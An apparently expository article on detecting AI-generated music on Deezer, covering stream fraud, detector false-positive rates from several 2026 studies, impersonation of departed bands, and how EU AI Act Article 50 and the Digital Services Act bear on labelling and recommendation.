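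AI-generated tracks get only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, but Deezer doesn't recommend them, so the low share doesn't prove that listeners reject them. Up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, for instance played by bots to collect royalties, and Deezer doesn't pay for streams it identifies as manipulated. Refusing payment may discourage fakers more than withholding recommendations does, because a faker who uses bots doesn't need recommendations to get streams.

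Detection errors matter at this scale. A service that receives 70,000 genuine tracks a day and wrongly flags 0.5% of them makes 350 mistakes a day, or nearly 128,000 a year. Deezer's real error rate is uncertain, and the estimates are far apart:

| Share of genuine tracks wrongly flagged | Where the rate comes from | Mistakes per day among 70,000 genuine tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | Deezer's claim for its commercial tool | Fewer than 7 |
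| 0.5% | Illustration | 350 |
| 5.6% | Deezer's published method in an outside test | 3,920 |

The lowest rate comes from Deezer's *Detect AI music*, a sales page for its detection tool. The company's research director told TechRadar that the tool was 99.8% accurate in Deezer's own tests. Schmahl says it misses about two in every 1,000 AI tracks, which would be about 180 of the 90,000 that arrive each day.

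The highest rate comes from *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026), which compared 11 detectors. The study ran nine of them on 8,672 tracks uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010, long before modern music generators existed. Deezer's published method did best but still flagged 5.6% of these tracks as AI. The next best flagged 20%. Liu and colleagues trained Deezer's method on their own collection, so the commercial version, which uses Deezer's data, may well do better. Even so, a claim of fewer than one mistake in 10,000 needs an independent test on unfamiliar music.

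The same experiments show that a faker could avoid detection by changing a track's pitch or timing. Deezer's published method missed 93.6% of the AI tracks that Liu and colleagues altered this way. Some other detectors caught many more of the altered tracks but wrongly flagged far more human music from the archive. AI music is also hard to detect when it plays in the background. *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring* (López-Ayala, Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 40 hours of real television recordings and found that the scores for AI and human music overlapped substantially.

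False alarms affect some musicians more than others. Boisvert (2026) reports in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* that several detectors, including SubmitHub and ACRCloud, flag electronic music most often, even synthesizer tracks from the 1980s. Boisvert doesn't name Deezer's detector. An independent musician who is wrongly flagged can lose their reputation, or their place on a platform that bans AI music. On Deezer, a wrongly flagged track would no longer be recommended but would stay in the catalogue, where listeners could still find it by searching.

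### Honest AI music

Even a perfect AI detector would catch different items from a rule against impersonation:

| Item | Would AI detection catch it? | Would a rule against impersonation catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI track under the missing band's name | Yes | Yes |
| Human soundalike under the missing band's name | No | Yes |
| AI track openly released as AI | Yes | No |
| Another real band's album | No | No |

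Deezer's policy removes openly labelled AI music from recommendations along with the fakes. The company justifies this by the amount of fraud. Most streams of AI tracks on Deezer are fraudulent, so the policy probably does real listeners little harm. But listeners who knowingly enjoy AI music don't need protection from it.

Listeners seem to want AI music labelled more than they want it excluded. Wendel reports that in Deezer's November 2026 survey, 80% of people wanted labels on AI music, while 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated tracks. Labels let listeners avoid AI music without removing it for people who just want some loud guitar music.

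When an AI-generated item uses a missing band's name, the useful label is "not by this band". A label saying "AI-generated" doesn't help much, because real bands use AI too and a fan might assume that the band had made an AI album. Deezer's exclusion also won't cover search, where fans look for a missing band, unless a user turns on its planned switch.

AI detection is still useful as evidence. If a track uses the name of a band that has left the service, comes from a new account and is flagged by the detector as AI-generated, the service has three reasons to hold it for review. A detector error alone wouldn't be enough to penalize an honest musician.

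### What EU law requires

The transparency rules for AI-generated content in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. They bind both the providers of AI systems and the deployers who use them, as Constantin (2026) explains in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*. Providers must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places, things or events and would falsely appear authentic.

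The marking duty now covers both new systems and those already on the market in August, whose providers had until 2 December to start marking their output. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The marks should make AI tracks easier to detect, since a service could look for a deliberate signal instead of accidental traces. But Article 50 doesn't require streaming services to look for the marks, show them to listeners or rank marked tracks lower. Its duties fall on whoever makes the generator and whoever uses it to produce a deepfake. The rules don't cover a human impostor. A song that copies a band's style without cloning the singer's voice may not count as a deepfake, and the Act allows a less prominent disclosure for evidently artistic works.

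The EU's Digital Services Act, fully in force since February 2024, deals with ranking more directly. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main factors their recommender systems use and any options people have to change them. The Commission designates platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as very large. Article 38 requires these services to offer a version of their recommender systems that doesn't rely on profiling. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to public debate, and the Act lists marking deepfakes as one possible measure.

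A listener who turned off profiling could still get the fake, because a search for the missing band matches the fake's name without using personal data. The risk rules are more promising for news than for music. If most newspapers left a very large platform in the EU, the Commission could reasonably ask the company what had replaced them, but one missing band would hardly count as a systemic risk. It's also debatable how much of a music service the Act covers, because the Act defines online platforms by the material their users supply, and most music reaches Spotify under licence from labels and distributors.

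Neither law specifically addresses substitution after a withdrawal, so a platform doesn't have to announce that a source has left, reserve the source's name, or prefer a genuine alternative to an imitation. Where it applies, the Digital Services Act does give people ways to challenge individual decisions. A band can report illegal content even after leaving the platform, and most platforms must give reasons when they remove or demote an upload, which would help a musician whose music a detector has wrongly flagged.

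Article 40 could also help researchers find out how common substitution is. It lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. A team studying news could request data on which items were available on Facebook or YouTube before and after a source left, and how often the ranking system showed each one.
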